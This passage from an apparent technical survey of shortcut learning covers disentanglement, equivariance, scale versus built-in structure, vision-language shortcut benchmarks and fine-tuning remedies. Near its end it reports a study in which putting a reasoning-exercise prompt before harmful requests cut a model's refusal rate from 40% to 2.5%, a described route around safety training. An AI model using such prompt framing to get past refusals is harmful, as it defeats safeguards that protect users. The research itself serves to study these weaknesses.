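The numbers u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal, and they determine the picture equally well. A learner that sees only pictures has no evidence that favors size and hue over u₁ and u₂, even though changing the size alone changes both u₁ and u₂.

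The theorem covers any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. There are infinitely many ways to recode such factors so that each new variable depends on every old one while the joint distribution stays the same. If the factors are uniformly distributed, for example, we can convert each one to a normal variable, rotate the result as above and convert back.

The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary data without an inductive bias, but a method may still succeed on real data if the data has structure that a well-chosen bias can exploit. The bias has to suit the data as well as the model, and Locatello and colleagues looked for signs that existing methods had such a bias. They trained 12,600 models, using six VAE-based methods, seven data sets with known factors, six penalty strengths, and 50 random seeds for each combination.

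The random seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to pick well-disentangled models without labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on another data set. The penalties made the randomly sampled codes less correlated, but researchers normally use the average code for each picture, and for most methods the numbers in that code became more correlated as the penalty grew.

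### Mixing the parts without breaking equivariance

A known symmetry group is a natural candidate for the missing bias. But the recoding of size and hue has a close counterpart among equivariant codes. Suppose f is equivariant and each transformation g multiplies the code by a matrix ρ(g). Choose any invertible matrix A and use Af as the new code. Then

A f(gw) = A ρ(g) f(w) = [A ρ(g) A⁻¹] A f(w)

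The new code is also exactly equivariant, and its matrix for g is A ρ(g) A⁻¹. For the object on the four-by-four grid, A could replace the column and hue pairs with their sum and difference.

| State | Column pair | Hue pair | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 0, hue 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| One step right | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| One step of hue instead | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

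Each step changes one pair in the original code but both pairs in the new one, so a classifier that reads only the sum cannot ignore hue. A penalty for violating equivariance gives both codes a perfect score if the network can learn its own matrices.

This mixture still satisfies the definition from Higgins and colleagues, which does not require the parts to line up with individual numbers in the code. Multiplying by A⁻¹ recovers the original pairs. Equivariance therefore does not determine where each factor sits in the code, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants to discard one.

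Other equivariant codes have no separate parts to recover. Consider

f(x, c) = (e^(2πi(x + c)/4), e^(2πi(x + 2c)/4))

The code loses no information, because subtracting the first angle from the second gives the hue, and subtracting the hue from the first angle gives the column. A step right turns both points by a quarter circle, while a step of hue turns the first by a quarter circle and the second by a half. Both factors therefore turn the points in both planes. No linear change of basis can separate the factors, because these planes are the only smaller parts of the code that every transformation maps to themselves. Higgins and colleagues state the general condition in terms of irreducible parts, which cannot be split further in this way. In a linearly disentangled code, each irreducible part changes under at most one Gᵢ.

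Fixing the matrices in advance removes both problems. If a designer requires a step to the right to rotate only the first plane and a step in hue to rotate only the second, then A must commute with those rotations, so it can only rotate or rescale each plane separately. The separation then comes from the designer's choice of matrices, and equivariance only carries it over to the encoder.

### Symmetric pictures force jumps in the encoder

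An encoder may be unable to satisfy even the right matrices. In *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) proved that no continuous encoder can give a finite group of transformations its own part of the code for all possible pictures. Ordinary neural networks are continuous, meaning that a small enough change to the picture changes the code only slightly.

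The trouble comes from symmetric pictures, such as the four-pixel row (1, 0, 1, 0), which had no unique standard pose for canonicalisation. Brighten its first pixel slightly, to (1.01, 0, 1, 0), and a shift by two places gives (1, 0, 1.01, 0). These two pictures are almost identical, but the position part of the code has to place them two steps apart, on opposite sides of the circle. This gap stays the same size however small the extra brightness is, so the encoder has to be discontinuous. An all-black picture is worse, because every shift leaves it unchanged and its single code would have to occupy all four positions at once. Bouchacourt and colleagues call these discontinuities topological defects.

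The grid with one object avoids the problem because none of its pictures is symmetric under a shift. Bouchacourt and colleagues point out that the theorem also does not establish how closely a continuous encoder can approximate a disentangled one. Their experiments, whose poor results had led them to look for a theoretical explanation, provide some evidence on this. Three kinds of VAE trained on rotated handwritten 4s mostly captured rotation in a single number. When the training data included all ten digits, rotation spread across the whole code, and no small group of directions contained it.

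They then trained an autoencoder with much more help, supplying the angle between the two pictures in each training pair. A fixed matrix rotated the first two numbers of the code by that angle and left the rest unchanged, so the network had to learn only the encoder and decoder. This worked for some digits but not others. On 2,000 simple shapes, the network often replaced the shape in the picture with a different, stereotyped one. Bouchacourt and colleagues could not rule out that a larger network with more training would do better in practice.

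Their alternative lets a transformation act on the entire code. For a cyclic group of K transformations, they divide the code into blocks of K numbers, and each transformation shifts every block by the same number of places. A linear encoder with this "shift operator" learned rotations, translations and combinations of the two, but the same encoder with the separated matrix failed. It failed because an invertible linear encoder can relate two matrices only if they have the same trace. For example, the matrix that shifts four pixels by one place has trace 0, but a matrix that rotates one plane by a quarter turn and leaves two numbers fixed has trace 2.

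Bouchacourt and colleagues propose calling a code disentangled if each factor has its own operator, even when every operator changes every number in the code. This definition also covers transformations whose order matters. But it loses the advantage that separate parts offered for avoiding shortcuts, because a classifier can no longer exclude a factor by leaving out some of the numbers. Removing the factor's influence would take a further step, such as summing each block.

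### Learning from observed changes

The remaining methods look for evidence or constraints that determine how transformations act on the code. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proved that still pictures do not provide this evidence. Suppose an object can be red, green or blue, and an action changes its colour in the order red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in another. The two worlds can produce the same collection of still pictures, but a code that is equivariant to one world's action is not equivariant to the other's.

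A learner can distinguish the worlds if it is trained on transitions, each consisting of a picture, an action and the next picture. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues used transitions from a world where a disc moved left, right, up and down. They trained a VAE together with one matrix for each action. The network learned a good approximation of the four-number code, with one rotating plane for horizontal movement and one for vertical. A VAE trained on still pictures used only two of its four numbers.

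But the separation came partly from how the designers constrained the matrices, not from transitions alone. For the left and right actions, they left a 2 × 2 block of the matrix free to learn and fixed the rest so that it could not change the other plane. They did the reverse for up and down. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn how each factor moves once someone has specified which actions belong together. The approach also leaves out irreversible actions, such as eating an object, because every action in a group must be reversible.

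Some later methods keep this division of labour. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) uses a given list of the numbers that each action must leave unchanged. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) instead jointly learns which parts of the code a transformation changes and how it changes them. The parts no longer need to be assigned by hand, but the learner still has to find a useful division.

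### Generators that commute

In *Commutative Lie Group VAE for Disentanglement Learning*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) returned to unlabelled still pictures and constrained the group itself. A Lie group is a group whose transformations vary smoothly, such as rotations by any angle. A matrix A, called a generator, describes a direction of change, and the matrix exponential exp(tA) is the transformation after moving a distance t in that direction.

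Their network represents each picture by the transformation that would produce it from a fixed reference picture:

g(t) = exp(t₁A₁ + t₂A₂ + … + tₘAₘ)

The model learns the generators A₁ to Aₘ during training, and the coordinates t₁ to tₘ are the disentangled code. For arbitrary generators, the effect of changing t₁ can depend on t₂. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all the generators commute (AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ), exp(t₁A₁ + … + tₘAₘ) equals the product of the terms exp(tᵢAᵢ) in any order. Each coordinate then controls its own subgroup. A stricter constraint, AᵢAⱼ = 0 for different i and j, also makes the effect of changing one coordinate independent of the others.

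They tested the parts of this design on dSprites, a collection of simple figures that vary in shape, size, orientation and position. The FactorVAE score measures how accurately a simple classifier can use the variation in the code to identify which factor was held constant. The mutual information gap measures how much more information about a factor the most informative number in the code contains than the second most informative one. Both scores are averages over ten runs.

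| Model | FactorVAE score | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 69.4 | 7.8 |
| With a layer shared by encoder and decoder | 74.6 | 12.9 |
| With the matrix exponential as well | 83.6 | 17.2 |
| With commuting generators as well | 85.5 | 25.4 |
| With zero products instead of commuting generators | 86.1 | 29.7 |

Most of the gain in the first score came before Zhu and colleagues applied either constraint. The constraints made more difference to the second score, where the stricter one did best. Its advantage may come partly from blocking the kind of mixing shown in the earlier table. If A₁ and A₂ commute, so do A₁ + A₂ and A₁ − A₂, so the mixed pair also satisfies the weaker constraint. The stricter constraint requires A₁A₂ and A₂A₁ to be zero. The product of the sum and the difference is then A₁² − A₂², which is generally not zero, so the mixed pair generally violates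 the stricter constraint.

Neither constraint guarantees that a generator corresponds to a real factor. The encoder can still mix factors when it associates pictures with transformations. Locatello and colleagues' theorem applies because the method uses no labels or transitions. The scores show that the bias suited these simple data sets. Zhu and colleagues note that commuting generators cannot represent separate rotations about three axes.

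### A fixed representation of the group

In *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks*, Ali, Liò and Vicary (2025) asked which matrices a network learns when they are not fixed in advance, and whether fixing those matrices from the start improves its predictions. Their answer involves the regular representation of a finite group. This has one number for each transformation in the group, and applying a transformation rearranges the numbers as it rearranges the group. For the group of four quarter turns, applying a turn shifts four numbers around a cycle, as one block of the shift operator does.

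To see why this structure appears, take a picture and its three rotated versions, and suppose their four codes are linearly independent. A quarter turn takes each code to the next, so it permutes four independent directions in the code, and this permutation is the regular representation. If the encoder is equivariant only to within an error ε, Ali and colleagues prove that the code contains matrices within ε√|G|/σ of the regular representation, where |G| is the number of transformations and σ measures how far the codes are from being linearly dependent.

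They also prove that when a smooth (real-analytic) encoder is trained by gradient descent, the codes of each training picture's transformed versions are either dependent for every setting of the weights, as in a network that is invariant by design, or independent with probability 1. The theorem does not cover networks with ReLU units, but these behaved the same way in the experiments. When Ali and colleagues let small networks learn their own matrices, the learned matrices were close to several copies of the regular representation.

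A network trained to ignore a transformation can still encode it. In another experiment, a penalty pushed the codes of a digit's four rotations together. This shrank the differences between the codes, but a linear classifier could still identify the rotation from the code with 60.6% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

The regular representation of a product of several groups is far from disentangled. With three cyclic factors of four values each, it has 64 dimensions. One responds to no factor, nine respond to exactly one, and the other 54 respond to two or three, so the code fails Higgins and colleagues' condition on irreducible parts for linear disentanglement. In a linearly disentangled code, the 64 versions of a picture span at most ten dimensions, so they are never linearly independent. An encoder that becomes equivariant, with a large enough code and no further restriction, will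 therefore almost surely have parts that mix factors.

Ali and colleagues used the regular representation to improve predictions, and measured accuracy rather than separation. They fixed the matrices acting on the code to as many copies of this representation as would fit, trained on transformed pictures, and penalised the difference between the code of a transformed picture and the transformed code of the original. The method adds no parameters. On pictures of two digits, each rotated or reflected independently, it averaged 86.8% accuracy over three runs. An ordinary convolutional network of the same size averaged 80.0%, and the best specialised architecture averaged 84.2% with about 40 times as many parameters.

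The benefit depended on choosing a suitable symmetry. On three-dimensional scans of organs, where the usual orientation helps identify the organ, the method scored 64.2%, while an ordinary network trained without rotated copies scored 92.0%. Most of this gap probably came from the rotated training data, because an ordinary network trained on the same rotated copies scored only 63.2%.

Ordoñez-Apraez, Kostić and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees*, describe equivariant codes that are disentangled by type of irreducible part rather than by the factors G₁ to Gₙ, so their work is consistent with the result about mixed parts. For a known finite group, they apply a fixed change of basis that divides the code into orthogonal blocks, one for each type. They prove that part of the prediction error then shrinks as though the training set were several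 times larger, provided that transformed inputs are as likely as the originals. Applied to the code with angles x + c and x + 2c, this change of basis would return the same two planes as separate blocks, and each would still depend on both position and hue.

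## The case for scale and varied data

The methods in the last two sections all depend on someone choosing the right symmetry. Other researchers would keep the architecture general and use more computation and more varied training data instead. On this view, a network that classifies cows by the grass was trained on too narrow a range of cow photographs, and widening that range would help more than changing the architecture.

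### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for general methods in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that across seventy years of AI research, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first. Progress then leveled off, and more general methods that could use more computation overtook those programs. In chess, deep search beat programs designed around human knowledge of the game. Similar things happened in Go, in speech recognition and in computer vision, where trained networks replaced hand-designed features. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

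Sutton's argument is a generalisation from history, and it does not deal with spurious features. His vision example also supports both scale and built-in structure, because he described the winning networks as using convolution, which is a built-in symmetry, and certain kinds of invariance. A designer therefore cannot tell from the essay which assumptions later methods will overtake.

Building in larger or more complex symmetries takes more computing time. Averaging over a larger group requires more runs of the network, and networks built for rotations in three dimensions often need special operations that run more slowly than the plain matrix multiplications AI chips are designed for. Training data also can't correct an exact constraint. Enough sixes and nines in the data would override a mild preference for rotation invariance, but a classifier that is exactly invariant to half turns will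 confuse the two digits however many examples it is trained on.

### Many sources, many shortcuts

More data of the same kind does not remove a shortcut, so the case for scale also depends on variety. The earlier two-weight model shows how variety can help. When its spurious feature always equalled three times the label, training moved the core weight towards 0.1 and the spurious weight towards 0.3.

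Now suppose the data come from m sources, each with its own shortcut. The background might give away the label in one collection of photographs and a watermark in another. In source j, the feature xⱼ equals 3y and the other shortcut features are zero, while the core feature equals y everywhere. The smallest weights that give every case a margin of at least 1 are

core weight = m/(m + 9), each shortcut weight = 3/(m + 9)

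A new case whose shortcut points the wrong way has a margin of (m − 9)/(m + 9).

| Sources | Core weight | Each shortcut weight | Margin when the shortcut is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.83 |

With more than nine sources, the model classifies the reversed cases correctly, even though no shortcut failed in training. The core weight helps with every source and each shortcut weight helps with only one, so relying on the core feature lets the model fit the training data with smaller weights overall.

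The result depends on the sources having different shortcuts. If they all share the same shortcut, one weight works for every source, and the solution stays at 0.1 and 0.3 however many sources we add.

### Two molecular models without built-in rotation

AlphaFold 3 dropped the built-in rotational symmetry of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Molecules seem well suited to built-in symmetry, because rotating a molecule does not change its chemistry. AlphaFold 2 gave each amino acid its own position and orientation and processed them in a way that preserved rotational symmetry. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from the coordinates of atoms. The model uses the raw coordinates with no equivariant layers,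 and it trains on randomly rotated and shifted copies of each structure.

"Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3" gives practical reasons for leaving out equivariance. Simplifying the corresponding part of AlphaFold 2 had reduced accuracy only slightly. Describing structures by orientations and bond angles suits proteins but becomes cumbersome when the system must also handle DNA, drugs and other molecules. The diffusion model didn't need equivariance to work, and leaving it out kept the architecture simple.

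Wang, Elhag and colleagues (2023) made a similar choice in *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*, whose title alludes to Sutton. They predicted conformers, the three-dimensional shapes that one molecule can take. Earlier methods modelled the rotation of individual bonds or used equivariant networks. Wang and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model directly on atomic positions, mainly to simplify the method and make the network easier to enlarge. Their model outperformed the earlier methods on standard benchmarks, and larger versions did better.

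Neither project isolates the effect of equivariance. AlphaFold 3 changed much else at the same time, and the larger conformer networks had many more parameters than the equivariant ones they beat. AlphaFold 3's designers also still used their knowledge of rotation, by putting it into the training data. Both cases show that a general network can reach leading accuracy without building in a symmetry that certainly holds. They provide little evidence about shortcuts, because neither project tested what happens when a spurious association changes.

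### What vision-language models know and what they use

Studies of shortcuts in large models need to test separately whether a model has learned the core feature, whether it uses that feature when a shortcut is also available, and whether fine-tuning on narrow data brings a shortcut back. A model that can distinguish code from prose may still sort texts by language if language also predicts the label in its fine-tuning data.

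Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested models that answer questions about pictures. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o picked out errors that a spurious feature might explain, and people reviewed its choices, leaving 194 questions. An umbrella, for example, might lead a model to answer that a sunny day is rainy. For each question, an image generator produced ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. Yang and colleagues kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower when the feature was present.

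They tested 15 models on the original photographs, the generated pictures with the misleading feature, and ordinary questions from the same sources. The table gives the accuracy of seven of the models.

| Model | Original photographs | Generated, misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
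| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original photographs. This result is less informative for GPT-4o, because the questions came from its own errors, than for the other models, which must have chosen the same tempting wrong answers unusually often. Larger models did not clearly do better. The larger Llama model scored lower than the smaller one on misleading pictures, although a gap of six points on 124 questions could easily be chance.

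The selection of questions makes the problem look worse than it is. With ten pictures of each kind, a model that is right half the time on both will show a gap of three or more in the required direction about 13% of the time. Any of three models could show such a gap, so some of the 124 questions probably passed by luck. The benchmark also measures how models behave on hard cases, not how often such cases occur. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't describe current systems.

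The failure came partly from not using knowledge the models already had. When Yang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to look for misleading features before answering, its accuracy on the original photographs rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, with no change to its weights. Two smaller models improved by about 14 points each. GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points, so it evidently had some ability to detect when its first choice was wrong. If the instruction had simply pushed it away from its first choice, which was usually wrong on the photographs, its accuracy on ordinary questions would have fallen further.

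Training on varied shortcuts helped much more. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated pictures with misleading features, then tested it on kinds of shortcut it had not seen in fine-tuning. Accuracy on the original photographs rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. This is good evidence that resistance to one kind of shortcut can carry over to another, which supports the case for varied data. However, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because models rely on shortcuts for part of their ordinary performance. The model may also have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which was always wrong in its fine-tuning data. When ordinary questions were added to the fine-tuning set, accuracy was 64.8% on the photographs and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

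Newer models still show the problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that report an absent object because its usual surroundings are present. To find such cases, the researchers removed the object from a picture and asked the model whether it was there. They then trained the model to stop giving the answers that depended on context. This made several models, including Qwen3.5-9B, name absent objects less often.

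Associations can also go unnoticed until someone searches for them. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied models that rank pictures by how well they match a word. It compared how often a feature appears among the top-ranked pictures with how often it appears in the whole collection. A second model describes the pictures, and its errors shrink the measured difference without reversing it, provided that its error rates are the same in both sets and it detects the feature better than chance. If it detects 80% of smiles and wrongly reports smiles on 20% of other faces, a true difference of 10 percentage points is measured as (0.8 − 0.2) × 10 = 6 points.

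For the word "good", the AIMv2 model favoured smiling faces. For "person", it ranked Asian women and men and smiling people disproportionately high. Fourteen of 15 such associations, across several models, had the same direction in a second collection of faces, so they are not accidents of one set of pictures. But they don't show that the models ignore the core feature, the presence of a person. Every picture shows a person, so the ranking must depend on something else.

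### Vision encoders that recognise the camera

Varied data helps least against a shortcut that appears in every training source, and cameras come close to providing one. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other systems to use. Without changing the encoders, they trained simple linear classifiers on these numbers to identify how the picture was taken or processed.

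Encoders trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, retained the most information about how pictures were taken and compressed. On one standard dataset, classifiers using some of these encoders identified the level of JPEG compression with over 80% accuracy, compared with about 17% by guessing. When testing for the camera's manufacturer, Ramos and colleagues masked 95% of each picture so that classifiers could not infer the answer from its subject. Accuracy still exceeded 20% for every caption-trained encoder and 30% for some, compared with 11% by guessing.

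Encoding the camera is harmless if later steps don't use it, so they also tested whether it interfered with recognition. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and tested how often an encoder could match a photograph to its partner in a collection. An encoder could score nearly perfectly when the wrong pictures came from the other type of camera, but below 85% when they came from the same type as the photograph being matched. In the cases it got wrong, its encodings of two different scenes taken with similar cameras were more alike than its encodings of one scene taken with two cameras.

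Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues traced this to the training data in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026). Photographers use longer lenses for football than for plots of land, so the traces a lens leaves in a photograph help predict its caption. These associations exist across much of the web, so collecting more pictures from it may not remove them. ImageNet-21k has roughly ten times as many photographs as ImageNet-1k, but its labels are more strongly associated with JPEG settings. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to such traces. Their training procedures also differed slightly, so this comparison alone does not prove that the data caused the greater sensitivity.

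Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence. In one, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class its own JPEG setting and varied how many of the class's images had that setting. The stronger the association, the more compression interfered with recognising objects. The networks also became better at detecting resizing and camera make, although the researchers had not linked either to the classes.

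They then built three training sets of 6.4 million captioned web photographs each, varying how strongly the topic was associated with the camera settings. The sets had Cramér's V values of 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166, on a scale from 0 for independence to 1 for perfect association. Networks trained on the set with the weakest association recognised content best and generally showed the least interference from the camera.

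All three sets were the same size, so the difference came from their composition. This supports using varied data but weakens the case for scale alone. Developers can also create the missing variety artificially. Training with random blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey made a network less sensitive to traces left by cameras and image processing, and raised its accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%.

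### Fine-tuning on narrow data

Even a model with good general knowledge is usually fine-tuned for a particular task, often on a much smaller and narrower dataset. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) examined two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the fine-tuning data, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared. This correlation does not prove that a model uses the word, so they had a language model rewrite sentences to remove a cue while preserving the meaning, then measured whether the classifier's prediction changed.

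BERT relied on nine of the ten cues tested and RoBERTa on six. The two have similar architectures, but RoBERTa's pretraining used about ten times as much text. The difference fits the idea that broader pretraining gives some protection, though far from complete, against shortcuts in later data. However, the two models' training also differed in other ways.

A cleaner experiment gave the model no clue about which feature the task required. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort passages into categories X and Y. All the X passages were code with Spanish text, and all the Y passages were English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted by language. The labels fitted both rules equally well, as they did when every cow stood on grass, so the result shows which rule the model favoured, not that it was unable to recognise code. When instructed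 to separate code from prose, the fine-tuned model did so.

The researchers repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features of text. They gave each feature a single strength score, much like a chess rating, and the stronger feature won in 92% of the pairs not used to estimate the scores. Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claims) were among the weakest. If the dishonest examples in a training set also share a tone of voice, a detector trained on them is likely to learn the tone.

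Scale changed this only partly. In a model with 27 billion parameters, all the safety-related features became stronger in fine-tuning, harmfulness most of all, but most were still weak compared with the other features. At this size, naming the intended feature in the instructions worked even for lying. An AI system carried out much of the project, and the project's researcher gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

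More varied examples often corrected the preference. The researchers added one of the missing combinations, such as Spanish prose labelled as prose, and tested the model on the other. The model followed the intended feature in 69% of pairs. It failed mostly when the shortcut was far stronger, especially when the intended feature was related to safety, such as lying. When the researchers added fewer counterexamples, their number mattered more than their share of the training set. A large fine-tuning set may therefore need no more counterexamples than a small one, but choosing them requires knowing which combination is missing.

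### Sentence patterns that stand in for subject matter

Some missing combinations are hard to anticipate. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that language models can associate a topic with a grammatical pattern, meaning the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in a sentence. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an openly available language model, on facts such as a place and its country or a work and its genre, always putting each kind of fact in its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on the same facts in the usual pattern, in the pattern of another kind of fact, in the usual pattern with words of opposite meaning, and in a natural rewording.

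| Model size | Usual pattern | Another kind's pattern | Usual pattern, opposite meaning | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% | 90% | 53% |
| 7 billion parameters | 92% | 51% | 90% | 75% |
| 13 billion parameters | 94% | 40% | 93% | 84% |

The larger models handled rewording much better, which counts in favour of scale. But all three models lost 40 to 55 points when a fact was written in the grammatical pattern of another kind of fact, and they kept giving the original answer when the words had the opposite meaning. The experiment's design partly explains this, because the sentences stated only in neutral terms that two things were related, so the pattern could be the best clue to which fact a sentence was about. The experiment shows that models of every size tested will use a grammatical shortcut when the data make it useful, but it doesn't measure how often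 ordinary data do so.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the effect in existing models by testing prompt patterns from a public fine-tuning collection. After they replaced some words with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the sentiment of short messages was 69% with familiar patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones. They classed a pattern as familiar for a given message if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and this selection alone would produce some gap. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether the model was trained on the collection.

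The same reliance could affect safety. Developers fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, but only some parts of the fine-tuning data contain refusals. A model may then learn not to refuse prompts with wording typical of the other parts. Shaib and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 with 1,000 harmful requests. The model refused 40% of the requests as written, but only 2.5% when the researchers put a prompt from a set of reasoning exercises in front of each one.

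Much of the effect seems to come from particular familiar words, so grammar is probably not the whole explanation. When Shaib and colleagues replaced words in the added prompt with synonyms but kept its grammatical pattern, the refusal rate returned to 35.7%. When they instead added a prompt from mathematics exercises, the rate rose to 48.1%. The model's refusals therefore depended heavily on wording unrelated to whether the request was harmful.

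## The case for changing the training signal

Some researchers keep most of the training data as it is and change how training uses it, instead of adding missing combinations. They argue that a network can usually represent the core feature, but that ordinary training lacks the information needed to identify the other feature as spurious. Their methods differ in where this information comes from and how much of it a developer has to supply.

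### Core features that the last layer underuses

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks learn the core feature even when they predict from the spurious one. They trained a classifier on the bird photographs, with 95% of the birds in their usual habitat. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% when plain grey replaced every background. For a network trained only on birds in their usual habitat, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as one trained on grey backgrounds, which scored 95.5%.

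That last network scored only 75.2% on images with the backgrounds restored, although it could not have learned to associate them with birds. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower accuracy too, so a low worst-group accuracy is not always due to a shortcut.

A classifier's last layer turns the features computed by the earlier layers into a weighted sum for each class. If those features already describe the bird, it may be enough to change the weights. Last-layer retraining does this in three steps:

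1. Train the whole network by empirical risk minimisation.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest unchanged.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.

In the earlier two-weight model, the first gradient on the spurious weight was 1.35 when 5% of the examples were exceptions. In a balanced set, where half the examples are exceptions, it is 0.5 × (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3) = 0, so the spurious weight stays at zero while the core weight grows.

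| Data | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, retrained | Average, ordinary | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land and water | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Celebrities' hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Contradiction between sentences | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fall because they weight each combination by its share of the training data, in which the spurious feature helps. The method needs group labels only for the small balanced set, but that set should contain examples the network has not trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training data worked considerably less well. A likely reason is that the network has memorised some exceptions and may give them features that no new exception would have.

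These results are good evidence that networks often learn more than they use. However, the bird classifier started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so it may already have learned to recognize bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten digit above a car or truck. Shah and colleagues had found that networks trained on similar pictures relied entirely on the digit. A new last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, but not when it always matched.

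Retraining the last layer was also less effective at reducing reliance on textures than on backgrounds. When an object's shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ImageNet classifier follows the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

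### Minimising the worst group's loss

If the earlier layers lack the core feature, the whole network has to train differently. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-served group:

θ̂ = arg min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q_g. After each training example, they multiply its group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that example and η is a step size, then rescale all the weights to sum to one. They also multiply the gradient step by the group's weight. With η = 0.1, a loss of 2 raises a group's weight by 22% before rescaling, and a loss of 0.1 raises it by 1%.

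This objective does little for a network that can memorise its training set. Such a network brings every group's loss close to zero, including the worst group's, so there is almost nothing left to reduce. On the celebrity photographs, group DRO with standard settings had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues then increased the penalty on large weights a thousandfold, so that the network could no longer fit every example. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO and fell to 37.8% with ordinary training. A network that must get some examples wrong can minimize its average loss by misclassifying the rare group. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

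Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant chosen by the developer. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

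With the best settings for each method, group DRO reached 91.4% on the birds, 88.9% on the celebrities and 77.7% on the sentence pairs, compared with 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% for ordinary training. It reduced average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. Sampling every group equally often worked nearly as well as group DRO on the photographs but did slightly worse than ordinary training on the sentence pairs.

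Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so it can remove a shortcut only if someone has already identified the spurious feature.

### Invariant risk minimisation

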